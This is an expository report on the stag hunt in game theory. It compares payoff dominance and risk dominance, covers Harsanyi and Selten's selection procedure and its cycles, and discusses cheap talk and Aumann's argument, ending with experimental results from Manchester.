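# Risk dominance and payoff dominance in the stag hunt

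## The stag hunt and its two stable outcomes

The stag hunt is a model in game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on other people's decisions. The players all get the best outcome if they all cooperate, but anyone who cooperates alone gets the worst payoff. Each player can instead choose a safe action with a middling payoff. Economists have used the model to study teams whose members can shirk and public goods that need enough contributors. Scholars of international relations know a version of it as the security dilemma.

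Payoff dominance and risk dominance are two principles for choosing among the stable outcomes of such a game. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten used both in their 1988 book *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games*. Payoff dominance selects the outcome that is better for everyone, while risk dominance selects the one that players would still aim for under greater doubt about what the others will do. In the best-known versions of the stag hunt, these are different outcomes.

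### Two hunters, four outcomes

In a story that goes back to Jean-Jacques Rousseau, two hunters must each choose whether to hunt stag or hare without seeing the other's choice. Neither can catch a stag alone. In *The Stag Hunt*, Skyrms (2001) gives each hunter a payoff of 4 if both hunt stag, 3 for hunting hare whatever the other does, and 0 for hunting stag alone. This report calls it the 4-3-0 game.

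| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hunt hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

The first number in each cell is the payoff of the hunter who picks the row. Both hunters know the whole table. The numbers measure how much a hunter values each result. A hunter who is unsure what the other will do picks the action with the higher expected payoff, which is the average of its possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities.

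A best response is an action that pays a player at least as much as any alternative, given what the other player does. The best response to a stag hunter is to hunt stag (4 rather than 3), and the best response to a hare hunter is to hunt hare (3 rather than 0). A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions, one for each player, in which each action is a best response to the other. Two of the four cells are therefore Nash equilibria, the one where both hunt stag and the one where both hunt hare. The other two cells are not equilibria, because the stag hunter would gain 3 by switching to hare and the hare hunter would gain 1 by switching to stag.

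Both equilibria are also strict, which means that each player's action is the only best response and anyone who leaves alone loses something. (The losses here are 1 and 3, and the calculation of risk dominance starts from them.)

One outcome is Pareto-superior to another if it is better for at least one player and worse for nobody. Hunting stag together is Pareto-superior to hunting hare together because each hunter gets a payoff of 4 instead of 3. Both hunters therefore prefer the stag equilibrium, but they can still end up in the hare equilibrium, where neither gains by switching to stag alone.

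### How sure a stag hunter has to be

Let q be the probability one hunter assigns to the other hunting stag. Hunting stag then has an expected payoff of 4 × q + 0 × (1 − q), or 4q. Hunting hare always yields 3. Hunting stag is therefore at least as good as hunting hare when 4q ≥ 3, or q ≥ 3/4.

That number is the game's belief threshold: the lowest probability of the other player hunting stag at which hunting stag is as good as hunting hare. The threshold is high enough that a hunter can think the other will probably hunt stag and still do better with the hare. At a probability of 0.7, for example, the stag's expected payoff is 2.8, which is less than the hare's. At 0.9 it rises to 3.6, and stag becomes the better choice.

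The threshold depends on how good the safe option is. Keep the 4 and the 0, and change only what a hare pays:

| Hare pays | Belief threshold | Stag's expected payoff at q = 1/2 | Better choice at q = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 2 | Stag |
| 2 | 1/2 | 2 | Neither |
| 3 | 3/4 | 2 | Hare |

All three games have the same two strict equilibria, and in all three hunting stag together is the better one. The games differ in how likely the other player must be to hunt stag for hunting stag to be the better choice. In *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, van Damme and Carlsson (1993) write the two-player game so that the risky action gives a payoff of 1 or 0 and the safe action gives x, a number between 0 and 1, which makes x equal to this threshold probability. Dividing every payoff in the 4-3-0 game by 4 gives their game with x = 3/4.

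The hare's value need not be fixed either. In *Strategic equilibrium*, van Damme (2002) used a stag hunt in which a hare hunter gets 3 if the other hunts stag and 2 if the other also hunts hare. Stag is then worth 4q and hare 3q + 2(1 − q), so the threshold is 2/3. The tension is much the same, and Skyrms also counted such small variations as stag hunts.

The 4-3-0 game has a third Nash equilibrium, exactly at the threshold, in which both hunters use mixed strategies. A mixed strategy is a set of probabilities over a player's actions. If one hunter hunts stag with probability 3/4, the other expects 3 from either action, so any mixture is a best response, including the same 3/4 mixture. The hunters are therefore in equilibrium when both hunt stag with probability 3/4. This equilibrium is a poor one because each hunter averages only 3, which hunting hare would guarantee, and in six hunts out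 of sixteen one of the two goes home with nothing.

As van Damme noted, a mixed strategy can represent the other player's belief about what someone will do, rather than deliberate randomisation. On this reading, the mixed equilibrium gives the value of q above which hunting stag is the better choice. Raising the value of a hare from 1 to 3 raises this threshold from 1/4 to 3/4, because a stag hunter then needs more confidence that the other player will also hunt stag. If the equilibrium were instead a forecast of behaviour, it would oddly imply that people hunt stag more often when hares are worth more.

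The same threshold appears in populations. Skyrms (2004), in *The Stag Hunt and the Evolution of Social Structure*, considered a large group in which the more successful action spreads. Stag hunters take over if more than 75 per cent of the group hunts stag, and hare hunters take over if less than that does. The range of starting points that leads to hare is three times as large as the range that leads to stag.

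### Payoff dominance, and its rival

Let u_i(s) be the payoff of player i at equilibrium s. Equilibrium s payoff-dominates equilibrium t if u_i(s) ≥ u_i(t) for every player i, with strict inequality for at least one. An equilibrium is payoff-dominant if it payoff-dominates every other equilibrium. Hunting stag together is payoff-dominant because it pays each hunter 4, while the hare equilibrium and the mixed equilibrium both pay 3. Some games have no payoff-dominant equilibrium. For example, if one equilibrium pays 2 to the first player and 1 to the second, and another pays 1 and 2, neither payoff-dominates the other.

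Payoff dominance depends only on the payoffs at equilibria. If the lone stag hunter's payoff changed from 0 to −1000, hunting stag together would still be payoff-dominant, but a hunter would have to be about 99.9 per cent sure that the other would hunt stag before trying it. Van Damme and Carlsson made this point with a bet. You win $10,000 if another person, whom you cannot contact, accepts a similar bet, and lose $90,000 if that person declines. Both accepting is the payoff-dominant equilibrium, but the bet is worth accepting only if you are at least 90 per cent sure that the other person will accept. They thought that many people would hesitate even after a chance to talk.

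In the 4-3-0 game, hunting hare is risk dominant because it is the better choice for a hunter who thinks the other is equally likely to hunt stag or hare.

Writers disagree about whether this conflict is part of what "stag hunt" means. The March 2022 version of the Wikipedia article *Stag hunt* defined the game as one with a risk-dominant equilibrium and a different, payoff-dominant one, and called similar games without the conflict "assurance games". The narrow usage sometimes appears where the payoffs don't support it. For example, *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* (2025) defines the stag hunt by the order of the payoffs alone, but then describes mutual defection (hare, in the terms used here) as the risk-dominant equilibrium. In its numerical example, two stag hunters get 3 each, two hare hunters get 1 each, and a lone stag hunter gets 0,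 while the payoff for hunting hare against a stag hunter starts at 1 and rises. When that last payoff is 1, the belief threshold is only 1/3, so stag is the better choice at even odds. Hare becomes risk-dominant only when the payoff exceeds 2.

*Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026) presents the stag hunt as a tension between the two principles but sets that payoff at exactly 2, where the threshold is 1/2 and risk dominance favours neither side. Others use the name more widely. Van Damme and Carlsson applied it for any x between 0 and 1. In *Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games with Planned Actions and Scouting*, Kuhle (2026) proved a result for stag hunts that holds "even when the safe, low payoff equilibrium is risk dominant", which allows for stag hunts in which it is not. This report uses the wider sense, in which a game can be a stag hunt whether or not hare is risk-dominant.

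### The difference from a prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma is the more famous model of failed cooperation, but cooperation fails there for a different reason. Two players each choose once whether to cooperate or defect. With the payoffs Skyrms used, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
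|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting yields 3 instead of 2 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. If a player believes the other will cooperate with probability q, the expected payoff is 2q from cooperating and 2q + 1 from defecting. Defecting is better by 1 at every value of q, so there is no belief threshold, and even a player certain of the other's cooperation should defect. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium.

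Unlike a player in the prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunter who is certain that the other will hunt stag has no temptation to defect, because hunting hare instead would lower the hunter's payoff by 1. To get self-interested players to cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma, someone has to change the payoffs, for instance by punishing defectors. In the stag hunt, players can cooperate under the existing payoffs if they have enough confidence in each other, which Skyrms called "a measure of trust".

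### Why stricter tests of equilibrium do not help

Game theorists have long known that some Nash equilibria are unreasonable, and they have devised tests, called refinements, to rule them out. Hillas and Kohlberg (1996) gave a typical example in *Foundations of Strategic Equilibrium*. The first player can end the game at once, which gives that player 2 and the opponent 5, or let the opponent choose between an outcome that gives them 4 and 1, respectively, and one that gives both 0. In one Nash equilibrium, the first player ends the game because the opponent plans to choose the zeros. But an opponent who actually had to choose would take the 1, so a refinement can rule out this equilibrium.

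This complaint doesn't apply to the stag hunt, because each hunter moves once and, at either equilibrium, each hunter's action is the only best response to the other's. Deleting dominated actions (those that are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse) doesn't rule out either equilibrium, because stag is better against stag and hare is better against hare.

Another family of refinements checks whether an equilibrium survives small mistakes. Suppose the other hunter means to hunt stag but mistakenly hunts hare with probability e. Stag is still the best response as long as e is below 1/4. If the other hunter means to hunt hare but mistakenly hunts stag with probability e, hare is the best response as long as e is below 3/4. These tests look at what happens as e shrinks towards zero, so both equilibria pass, and the hare equilibrium's larger margin doesn't affect the result.

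In a survey written mostly in 1994, van Damme concluded that a strict equilibrium passes every refinement test proposed so far. Van Damme and Carlsson made the same point about the stag hunt. They found it intuitive that a higher x should make the safe outcome more likely, and reported that experiments on similar games suggested the same, but the formal refinements did not support this intuition.

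Hillas and Kohlberg distinguished refinement, which finds what is wrong with some equilibria, from equilibrium selection, which chooses among several equilibria that have nothing wrong with them. They illustrated the distinction with a game in which two players get 10 each if they both choose one action, 1 each if they both choose the other, and 0 if they fail to match. They conceded that settling for 1 looks silly but insisted that it is self-enforcing, because a player who expects that outcome has no reason to do anything else.

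### The question that remains

Neither hunter knows what the other will do. Game theorists call this strategic uncertainty, as distinct from uncertainty about the payoffs, and further study of the payoff table will not remove it. One hunter should hunt stag if the other is at least 75 per cent likely to, but the other is reasoning the same way, so the first hunter's estimate must partly be an estimate of the second hunter's estimate of the first. Whether both expect stag or both expect hare, their expectations will prove correct.

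Seeing each other's preparations would help the players a good deal. In the model Kuhle analysed, players see imperfect signals of these preparations and can revise their plans before acting. As the signals become cheap and precise, and with a small chance of error built in, the probability of the payoff-dominant outcome approaches one. It is harder to say what players should choose, and what they will choose, when neither can see the other's choice.

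As van Damme explained, a theory of what players should do defeats itself if they would want to disobey it once it became common knowledge. Advising every hunter to choose stag would pass this test, and so would advising every hunter to choose hare.

The evidence on what people do is also mixed. Van Damme and Carlsson pointed to experiments in which subjects often failed to reach the better equilibrium. Skyrms described experiments in which stag was the most common choice in the first round, and in which groups that played repeatedly with changing partners converged sometimes on stag and sometimes on hare, depending on where they had started. These findings are compatible. With a threshold of 3/4, even if a 60 per cent majority of a group begins by hunting stag, its members would do better by hunting hare against partners drawn at random from that group.

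## How risk dominance is calculated, and why it can run in a circle

For games with two players and two actions, Harsanyi and Selten defined risk dominance only by what each player loses by leaving an equilibrium while the other stays. In the 4-3-0 game these deviation losses are 1 at the stag equilibrium and 3 at the hare equilibrium. Let d_i(s) be player i's deviation loss at equilibrium s. Equilibrium s risk-dominates equilibrium t if

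d_1(s) × d_2(s) > d_1(t) × d_2(t).

The product of the players' losses is 1 × 1 = 1 at the stag equilibrium and 3 × 3 = 9 at the hare equilibrium, so hare risk-dominates stag. If the products are equal, neither equilibrium risk-dominates the other. This happens when the payoff for hunting hare is 2, because every loss is then 2.

In a symmetric game both players have the same losses, so comparing the squares gives the same result as comparing the losses. Hare is risk dominant in the 4-3-0 game because 3 − 0 is more than 4 − 3, or equivalently, because 3 + 3 is more than 4 + 0. Halving both sides of the second comparison gives the expected payoffs of hare and stag against an opponent who is equally likely to choose either. *Playing it Safe* (2023) and Miękisz's lecture notes in *Evolutionary game theory and population dynamics* (2018) both state risk dominance for symmetric games in this form.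 In Miękisz's example, hunters get 5 each for a shared stag and 3 for a hare. The products are 4 for stag and 9 for hare, and the expected payoffs at even odds are 2.5 for stag and 3 for hare, so both tests select hare. The 50-50 test is also equivalent to checking whether the belief threshold is above or below 1/2.

### Why the losses are multiplied

The 50-50 test can fail when the hunters have different payoffs. For example, the first hunter's payoffs could stay the same while the second hunter gets 6 for a shared stag, 1 for a hare and 0 for hunting stag alone.

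| | Second hunts stag | Second hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **First hunts stag** | 4, 6 | 0, 1 |
| **First hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 1 |

At even odds, the first hunter prefers hare, with an expected payoff of 3 against 2 for stag, while the second prefers stag, with 3 against 1 for hare. Risk dominance can still be decided by multiplying what each hunter would lose by deviating alone. The losses are 1 and 5 at the stag equilibrium and 3 and 1 at the hare equilibrium, so stag is risk dominant because its product is 5 and hare's is 3.

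Adding the losses would also favour stag here, by 6 to 4, but that result depends on the units. Payoff numbers represent how one person ranks outcomes and gambles over them, and multiplying all of that person's numbers by ten leaves the ranking unchanged. If we do this to the first hunter, whose losses become 10 and 30, the sums are 15 for stag and 31 for hare, so hare now wins even though neither hunter's preferences have changed. The products become 50 and 30, so stag still wins in the same ratio as before. To add losses across people, we would need a common unit for their satisfaction, which the payoff table doesn't provide.

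Van Damme gave an equivalent test that uses belief thresholds. A hunter's threshold for stag is the loss at hare divided by the sum of that hunter's two losses. It is 3/4 for the first hunter and 1/6 for the second. Stag risk-dominates hare exactly when the two thresholds add up to less than 1. Here they add up to 11/12, so stag risk-dominates, because the second hunter's low threshold just offsets the first hunter's high one. In the 4-3-0 game they add up to 3/2, so hare risk-dominates.

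The thresholds can also be drawn on a square whose sides measure the probability that each hunter chooses stag. Both hunters would respond with stag in a rectangle of area 1/4 × 5/6 = 5/24, and both would respond with hare in a rectangle of area 3/4 × 1/6 = 3/24. The equilibrium with the larger rectangle, here both hunters choosing stag, is risk-dominant.

The product comes from bargaining theory. John Nash's 1950 bargaining solution selects the agreement that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over what they would get without an agreement. Like risk dominance, it gives the same answer whatever units each side uses. Risk dominance replaces those gains with deviation losses. Nash's solution measures every possible agreement against the same breakdown payoffs, while risk dominance measures each equilibrium against what a hunter would get by switching alone, which is 3 at the stag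 equilibrium and 0 at the hare equilibrium. If both hunters measured both equilibria from 0, stag would have the larger product, 16 to 9.

### Four conditions that lead to the product

Harsanyi and Selten also showed that the product rule follows from four conditions on how to compare two strict equilibria in a two-player, two-action game:

1. Either one equilibrium dominates the other, or the other dominates it, or neither does.
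2. If the game is symmetric and the players disagree about which equilibrium is better, neither dominates.
3. Two games with the same best responses get the same answer.
4. If an equilibrium wins or ties, then raising one player's payoff at that equilibrium, with everything else fixed, makes it win.

The proof starts from the fact that best responses in these games depend only on the two belief thresholds. By the third condition, which equilibrium risk-dominates also depends only on those thresholds. Consider a symmetric game where one equilibrium pays 2 and 1, the other pays 1 and 2, and a mismatch pays nothing. The thresholds for the first equilibrium are 1/3 and 2/3. In symmetric games with opposed preferences, the thresholds always add up to 1, and such games are ties by the second condition. By the third condition, every other game whose thresholds add up to 1 is also a tie. Raising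 a payoff at an equilibrium lowers one of its thresholds, so by the fourth condition an equilibrium risk-dominates the other when its thresholds add up to less than 1.

Van Damme and Carlsson, who criticised other parts of the theory, called this set of axioms "convincing". The third is the easiest to dispute. Suppose each hunter in the 4-3-0 game gets a bonus of 2 whenever the other hunts hare. A lone stag hunter now gets 2 and two hare hunters get 5 each, while the other payoffs stay at 4 and 3. Neither hunter can influence their own bonus, so the best responses and the losses of 1 and 3 don't change. But hunting hare together is now the payoff-dominant equilibrium. The third axiom requires the same choice in both games, so anyone who thinks rational players should consider what is better for everyone has to reject it as a condition on the final choice. As van Damme noted, Harsanyi and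 Selten's full theory, which puts payoff dominance first, doesn't satisfy it.

The product rule also fails a different test of consistency. Brandl and Brandt (2023), in *A Robust Characterization of Nash Equilibrium*, proved that every refinement of Nash equilibrium violates at least one of three axioms. One axiom requires that if players would choose the same actions in two games, they also choose them in any weighted average of the two. Risk dominance violates this axiom in a constructed example. In one game, the first hunter's losses are 4 at stag and 1 at hare, and the second hunter's are 4 and 12. Stag is risk dominant because its product of losses is 16, while hare's is 12. In the other game, the hunters' losses are swapped, so stag is risk dominant again. If a fair coin decides which game they are in, and they must act before seeing it, each hunter's expected losses are 4 at stag and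 6.5 at hare. Hare is now risk dominant, with a product of 42.25 against 16 for stag.

### Comparing two equilibria in a larger game

With more actions or players, a single threshold no longer describes a player's best responses. Harsanyi and Selten therefore replaced the formula with a procedure that compares two equilibria at a time. It gives the players initial beliefs, then adjusts those beliefs until they fit the players' plans.

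Let the two candidates be s and t. Each player supposes that the others have already settled on one of them, assigns some probability z to s, and picks the best response. The others don't know this player's z and have no reason to favour any value, so by the principle of insufficient reason they treat every z between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The probability they assign to the player taking an action is then the share of z values for which that action is best.

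In the 4-3-0 game, stag is best only when z is above 3/4, so each hunter expects the other to hunt stag with probability 1/4. This is lower than even odds and below the 3/4 threshold, so both choose hare. In the game with unequal hunters, the second hunter expects the first to hunt stag with probability 1/4, which is above the second's threshold of 1/6. The first expects the second to hunt stag with probability 5/6, which is above the first's threshold of 3/4, so both choose stag. The procedure agrees with the product rule in every two-player, two-action game, because each hunter chooses stag exactly when the two thresholds add up to less than 1.

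In larger games the first plans may not form an equilibrium. When they don't, Harsanyi and Selten use the tracing procedure. It runs through a series of imaginary games in which each player's payoff is a weighted average of the payoff against the initial beliefs, with weight 1 − t, and the payoff against the others' current plans, with weight t. As t rises from 0 to 1, players change their plans whenever another action becomes better.

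The 4-3-0 game shows how this works from arbitrary starting beliefs. Suppose the first hunter thinks the second will hunt stag with probability 0.8, while the second thinks the first will do so with probability 0.7. The first then plans to hunt stag and the second plans to hunt hare. As t rises, each hunter gives more weight to the other's actual plan. The first hunter's expected payoff from stag starts at 3.2 and falls to 3, the payoff from hare, when t reaches 1/16. The second hunter would switch to stag only at t = 1/6, so the first switches to hare before then and both end up hunting hare.

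If the procedure ends at one of the two candidates, that candidate risk-dominates the other. If it ends anywhere else, neither does. (The simple version just described breaks down for a few starting beliefs, such as those that make both hunters switch at the same moment. Harsanyi and Selten devised a second version to cover these cases.)

### Three equilibria that beat one another in turn

With three or more equilibria, risk dominance is tested one pair at a time, and the results can form a cycle in which A risk-dominates B, B risk-dominates C, and C risk-dominates A. The table below gives the row player's payoffs in a symmetric game constructed to show this.

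| | Other plays A | Other plays B | Other plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Play A** | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| **Play B** | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| **Play C** | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Each action is the only best response to itself, so the game has three strict equilibria where both players choose the same action. Each equilibrium gives both players a payoff of 2, so payoff dominance can't rank them.

A player who switches from A to B while the other stays at A loses 2, and one who switches from B to A while the other stays at B loses 1. The product of the two players' losses is therefore 4 for A and 1 for B, so A risk-dominates B. The same losses apply in the other two comparisons, where B risk-dominates C and C risk-dominates A. Harsanyi and Selten's longer procedure gives the same results. When comparing A and B, it starts from the belief that the other player chooses A with probability 2/3 and B with probability 1/3.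 Under that belief, A has an expected payoff of 5/3, while B and C each have an expected payoff of 2/3.

The circle arises because each match uses a different belief. The match between A and B puts zero probability on C, and the match between B and C puts zero probability on A. A player with one belief about all three actions could not rank them in a circle, because each action would have a single expected payoff and the ranking would follow those payoffs. If that belief gave A, B and C equal probabilities, each action would have an expected payoff of 1.

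Harsanyi and Selten knew about the problem. Van Damme reported that their book contains an example of intransitive risk dominance. Their full procedure doesn't need one equilibrium to beat all the others. It keeps the least dominated candidates and compares them again. If several are still left, it averages their strategies, runs the tracing procedure from that average, and replaces those candidates with the result.

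In the game above, each of the three equilibria is risk-dominated by one of the others, so none is eliminated. Averaging them means playing each action with probability 1/3, which is itself an equilibrium. The players then fail to match two times out of three and get 1 each on average, half of what any of the three original equilibria would give them. That is a large loss to accept for a unique answer, but Harsanyi and Selten wanted a theory that uses only the mathematical structure of the game, and that structure doesn't distinguish A from B or C.

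Researchers still use versions of this procedure when they need one prediction per game. *General Social Agents* (2025) used a slightly modified version to select one equilibrium for each of 1,487 games. It filtered the Nash equilibria by Pareto efficiency, symmetry and risk dominance, and used tracing methods to break any remaining ties. The selected equilibria were in pure strategies in 59 per cent of the games.

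The procedure can also conflict with more basic principles. *On Dominance Solvable Games and Equilibrium Selection Theories* (van Damme, 1990) shows that even when repeatedly deleting dominated actions leaves only one equilibrium, Harsanyi and Selten's solution can be a different one.

Later authors mostly dropped the requirement that every game have a winner. *Stochastic Coalitional Better-response Dynamics and Strong Nash Equilibrium* (2015) calls an equilibrium of a larger symmetric game risk-dominant only if it wins all its pairwise matches, so the game above has no risk-dominant equilibrium. *Stochastic stability in spatial games* considers populations whose members usually choose a best response but occasionally make mistakes. It finds that even an equilibrium that wins every match need not be the one that persists as mistakes become rare.

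That work favors a stricter notion, global risk dominance, which *Coordination problems on networks revisited* (2021) also describes. An action qualifies if it is a best response to every belief that gives it probability 1/2, however the other half is divided. This rules out circles, since a player who thinks an opponent is equally likely to play either of two actions can't strictly prefer both. But no action in the game above qualifies. A fails because, against an opponent who is equally likely to play A or C, its expected payoff is 1 and C's is 1.5, and B and C fail in the same way.

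In *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information*, Harsanyi (1995) dropped pairwise comparisons. He estimated a theoretical probability for each equilibrium from the strength of the players' incentives and selected the equilibrium with the highest probability. Ranking equilibria by a single number can produce ties but not circles, which is also why circles don't arise in games with a potential function.

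### Why believe the other player is undecided?

All these calculations start from an assumed belief about the opponent that isn't in the payoff table. In a symmetric game, it is enough to assume that the opponent is equally likely to choose either action. In the longer procedure, each player assumes that the others already know the solution, while the others assume that this player doesn't know it and could hold any belief. Van Damme and Carlsson objected that the selection rule is somewhat ad hoc because theorists in this tradition simply postulate a uniform prior within a fixed scheme. They preferred to derive the players' uncertainty from small errors in what each player observes about the payoffs.

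An old difficulty with the principle of insufficient reason is that its result depends on how we count the possibilities. Suppose the payoff from hare is 1.8, so that the belief threshold is 0.45. If stag and hare are equally likely, the probability of stag is 1/2, which is above the threshold, so stag is the better choice. But if we list brown hares and white hares as separate actions with the same payoffs, and give all three actions equal probability, the probability of stag falls to 1/3 and hare becomes the better choice. Harsanyi and Selten's procedure handles this particular case by merging equivalent actions first, but doing so requires a judgement about which possibilities deserve equal weight, and the principle can't provide that judgement.

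A hunter who knows the theory also has no reason to keep the starting belief. If risk dominance is the accepted rule in the 4-3-0 game, the other hunter will certainly hunt hare, so a probability of 1/4 for stag is wrong. Harsanyi and Selten can reply that the starting belief is only preliminary and that the tracing procedure corrects it. But the correction leads to whichever equilibrium the starting belief favours. If both hunters began by giving stag a probability of 0.8, tracing would take them to the stag equilibrium, where their beliefs would be just as correct.

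A more modest defence is that the uniform prior often needn't be accurate. In the 4-3-0 game the threshold is 3/4, so even a fairly optimistic hunter still chooses hare. The defence weakens as the threshold approaches 1/2. With a hare worth 2.1 the threshold is 0.525, and a slight lean towards stag reverses the result. Olcina and Urbano tried to do without a precise prior. Their players start from imprecise beliefs that satisfy some weak axioms and then reason about each other, and for a large class of such reasoning processes they reach the risk-dominant equilibrium. The conclusion then depends less on one particular belief, but it still depends on the axioms and the kind of reasoning allowed.

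Crawford (1997), in *Learning Dynamics, Lock-in, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games*, doubted that theory alone could determine what players believe. He cited Thomas Schelling, who compared such attempts to trying to prove "by purely formal deduction, that a particular joke is bound to be funny". In the experiments Crawford analysed, subjects chose among seven levels of effort in games similar to the stag hunt. Their first choices varied considerably, although they had identical roles, preferences and information. A theory that deduces one belief from the payoffs can't explain this variation. The variation is evidence against using Harsanyi and Selten's starting beliefs to describe what people think, though it doesn't refute their theory, which describes ideally rational players.

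People may not choose an equilibrium even when it is both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant. *Why Do Experimental Subjects Choose an Equilibrium which Is Neither Payoff Nor Risk Dominant?* reports an experiment in which one of the two strict equilibria was both, but only half of the subjects chose its action.

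## Arguments for the better outcome, and whether talking helps

The usual argument for payoff dominance is that the hunters can act on the agreement they would make if they could talk. In the 4-3-0 game, they would agree to hunt stag together, and neither would gain by breaking the agreement alone. Each can work this out without meeting the other and knows that the other knows it too, so both can act as if they had already agreed.

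Van Damme and Carlsson described this as an appeal to Thomas Schelling's principle of tacit bargaining. The principle is closely related to his idea of a focal point, an outcome that stands out so clearly that each player expects the other to expect it. Suppose two people win a prize if they pick the same box from nine grey ones and one red one. Both will probably pick the red box, even though it is worth no more than the others. In the stag hunt, the higher payoffs make the stag equilibrium stand out in a similar way, and many game theorists regard it as the natural focal point.

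But hare also stands out, as the only safe action. *Coordination in stag hunt games* (Silva, 2024) builds on this idea with a selection criterion that weighs the salience of the stag's payoff against that of the risk, and allows for differences between individuals. In data from ten experiments, this criterion predicted choices better than the other selection methods tested. If Silva is right, which outcome is focal depends on both the payoffs and the player.

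### From "best for us" to "best for me"

Van Damme and Carlsson had a more basic objection. The argument from tacit bargaining identifies the best plan for the pair, but the pair doesn't choose anything. Each hunter chooses alone, and the fact that both would gain from hunting stag doesn't raise the chance that the other will do it to the required 75 per cent. Van Damme and Carlsson thought that the argument came close to simply assuming collective rationality, and they wanted a theory that starts from individual decisions. (Defenders of team reasoning accept the point and change the question that each player asks.)

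In their bet on a stranger, you win $10,000 if the stranger accepts too and lose $90,000 if not, so the value of accepting depends on how sure you are that the stranger will accept. You gain $5,000 on average if you are 95 per cent sure, but lose $5,000 on average if you are 85 per cent sure. You can't work out which probability is closer to the truth just from knowing that you would both be better off accepting.

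Harsanyi and Selten knew that the justification for payoff dominance was open to question, but they still ranked it above risk dominance. In a two-player, two-action game with two strict equilibria, their theory selects the payoff-dominant equilibrium if there is one, and uses risk dominance only if there isn't. It therefore selects stag in the 4-3-0 game, even though hare is risk-dominant.

Harsanyi and Selten did not claim to derive their ranking of payoff dominance above risk dominance from each player's self-interest. They warned that free communication "in itself may not help", and wrote that anyone who considers payoff dominance essential to rational play has to build it into the concept of rationality from the start. Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997) quote this passage in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* and saw the influence of Robert Aumann in it.

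### A promise that anyone would make

Aumann published his argument in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990). It uses a stag hunt in which a hare hunter does slightly better if the other player hunts stag:

| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Hunt hare** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

The belief threshold is 7/8, and hare is risk-dominant. Suppose the hunters can now talk before they choose. Their messages are cheap talk, meaning that they bind nobody and have no direct effect on payoffs.

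A hunter who has privately decided to hunt hare gets 8 if the other hunts stag and 7 otherwise, so this hunter wants the other to hunt stag. A hunter who has decided to hunt stag wants the same thing, because the payoff is 9 if the other hunts stag and 0 otherwise. If promises have any influence, both kinds of hunter will promise to hunt stag. The listener can work this out and will learn nothing from the promise. Aumann concluded that an agreement on the better equilibrium "conveys no information about what the players will do" (quoted in Charness (2000), *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*).

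This is a serious problem for tacit bargaining, because an imagined conversation can't make the hunters any surer of each other if a real one wouldn't.

Harsanyi and Selten had already discussed Aumann's example in their 1988 book, according to *Pre-Play Communications and Credibility*, the working-paper version of Charness's study. They kept payoff dominance as an assumption then, but Harsanyi wrote in his 1995 paper that further reflection on Aumann's arguments had convinced him to "use only risk dominance as choice criterion among different equilibria".

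Aumann's argument is a better explanation of why Harsanyi gave up payoff dominance than of why he kept risk dominance. If promises carry no information, each hunter keeps the beliefs they had before the conversation. A hunter who already thought the other was 90 per cent likely to hunt stag should still hunt stag. To conclude that the hunters should hunt hare, we need a further argument about their initial beliefs, and the uniform prior behind risk dominance has its own problems.

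### Hunters with no reason to lie

In the 4-3-0 game, a hare hunter gets 3 whatever the other hunter does. Someone who means to hunt hare therefore gains nothing by promising to hunt stag, which makes Aumann's argument much weaker. An indifferent hunter might still lie, but even a slight preference for honesty would make the promise informative.

Suppose a shared stag pays 8, a hare always pays 7 and a lone stag hunter gets 0. Adding a bonus of 1 for each hunter whenever the other hunts stag turns this stag hunt into Aumann's game. The threshold is 7/8 in both games. The bonus changes only whether a hare hunter cares what the other does. Economists call such an effect of one person's action on another's payoff a spillover.

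Spillovers matter even more when the hunters don't know each other's payoffs. Suppose a few hunters in the 4-3-0 game live beside a rabbit warren and get 5 for a hare whatever their partner does. They will always hunt hare and have no reason to hide it, so talking can distinguish them from the other hunters. If they also got a bonus whenever their partner hunted stag, they would have a reason to pretend to be stag hunters.

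Joseph Farrell replied to Aumann's argument in 1988, before it appeared in print. He found it compelling if a player decides what to do before choosing a message, but thought matters were "rather unclear" if the message comes first. In Aumann's game, an undecided sender who expects the listener to believe a promise to hunt stag does best by keeping it, for a payoff of 9 instead of 8. A sender who expects disbelief does best by hunting hare. Both expectations are consistent with rational play, so rationality alone doesn't determine whether talking works.

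Farrell and Matthew Rabin took up the question again in 1996. They called a message self-committing if the sender would want to carry it out once the listener believed it. A different property is that the sender wants the listener to believe the message only when it is true, which makes the message self-signalling. A promise to hunt stag does well on both counts in the 4-3-0 game, but in Aumann's game it is only self-committing:

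| Game | If believed, does the sender gain by keeping the promise? | Does a sender who won't keep it want to be believed? |
|---|---|---|
| 4-3-0 game | Yes, 4 instead of 3 | Indifferent, 3 either way |
| Aumann's game | Yes, 9 instead of 8 | Yes, 8 instead of 7 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | No, 2 instead of 3 | Yes, 3 instead of 1 |

Farrell and Rabin accepted Aumann's logic but suspected that talking would still do a good deal to bring the hunters to the stag.

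### Promises in Manchester

Clark and colleagues tested this with 160 people at the University of Manchester. Each person played ten rounds, with a new partner every time. In one game, a hare was always worth 800 points, a shared stag was worth 1,000 to each player, and a lone stag hunter got nothing. This is the structure of the 4-3-0 game, with a threshold of 4/5. The other game had Aumann's structure, with a hare worth 900 against a stag hunter and 700 against a hare hunter, which put the threshold at 7/8. In half the sessions, both players simultaneously announced an intention before choosing, and were told that they didn't have to keep to it.

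| | Hare always pays the same | Aumann's structure |
|---|---|---|
| Both hunted stag, without messages | 2% | 5.5% |
| Both hunted stag, with messages | 70% | 18.5% |
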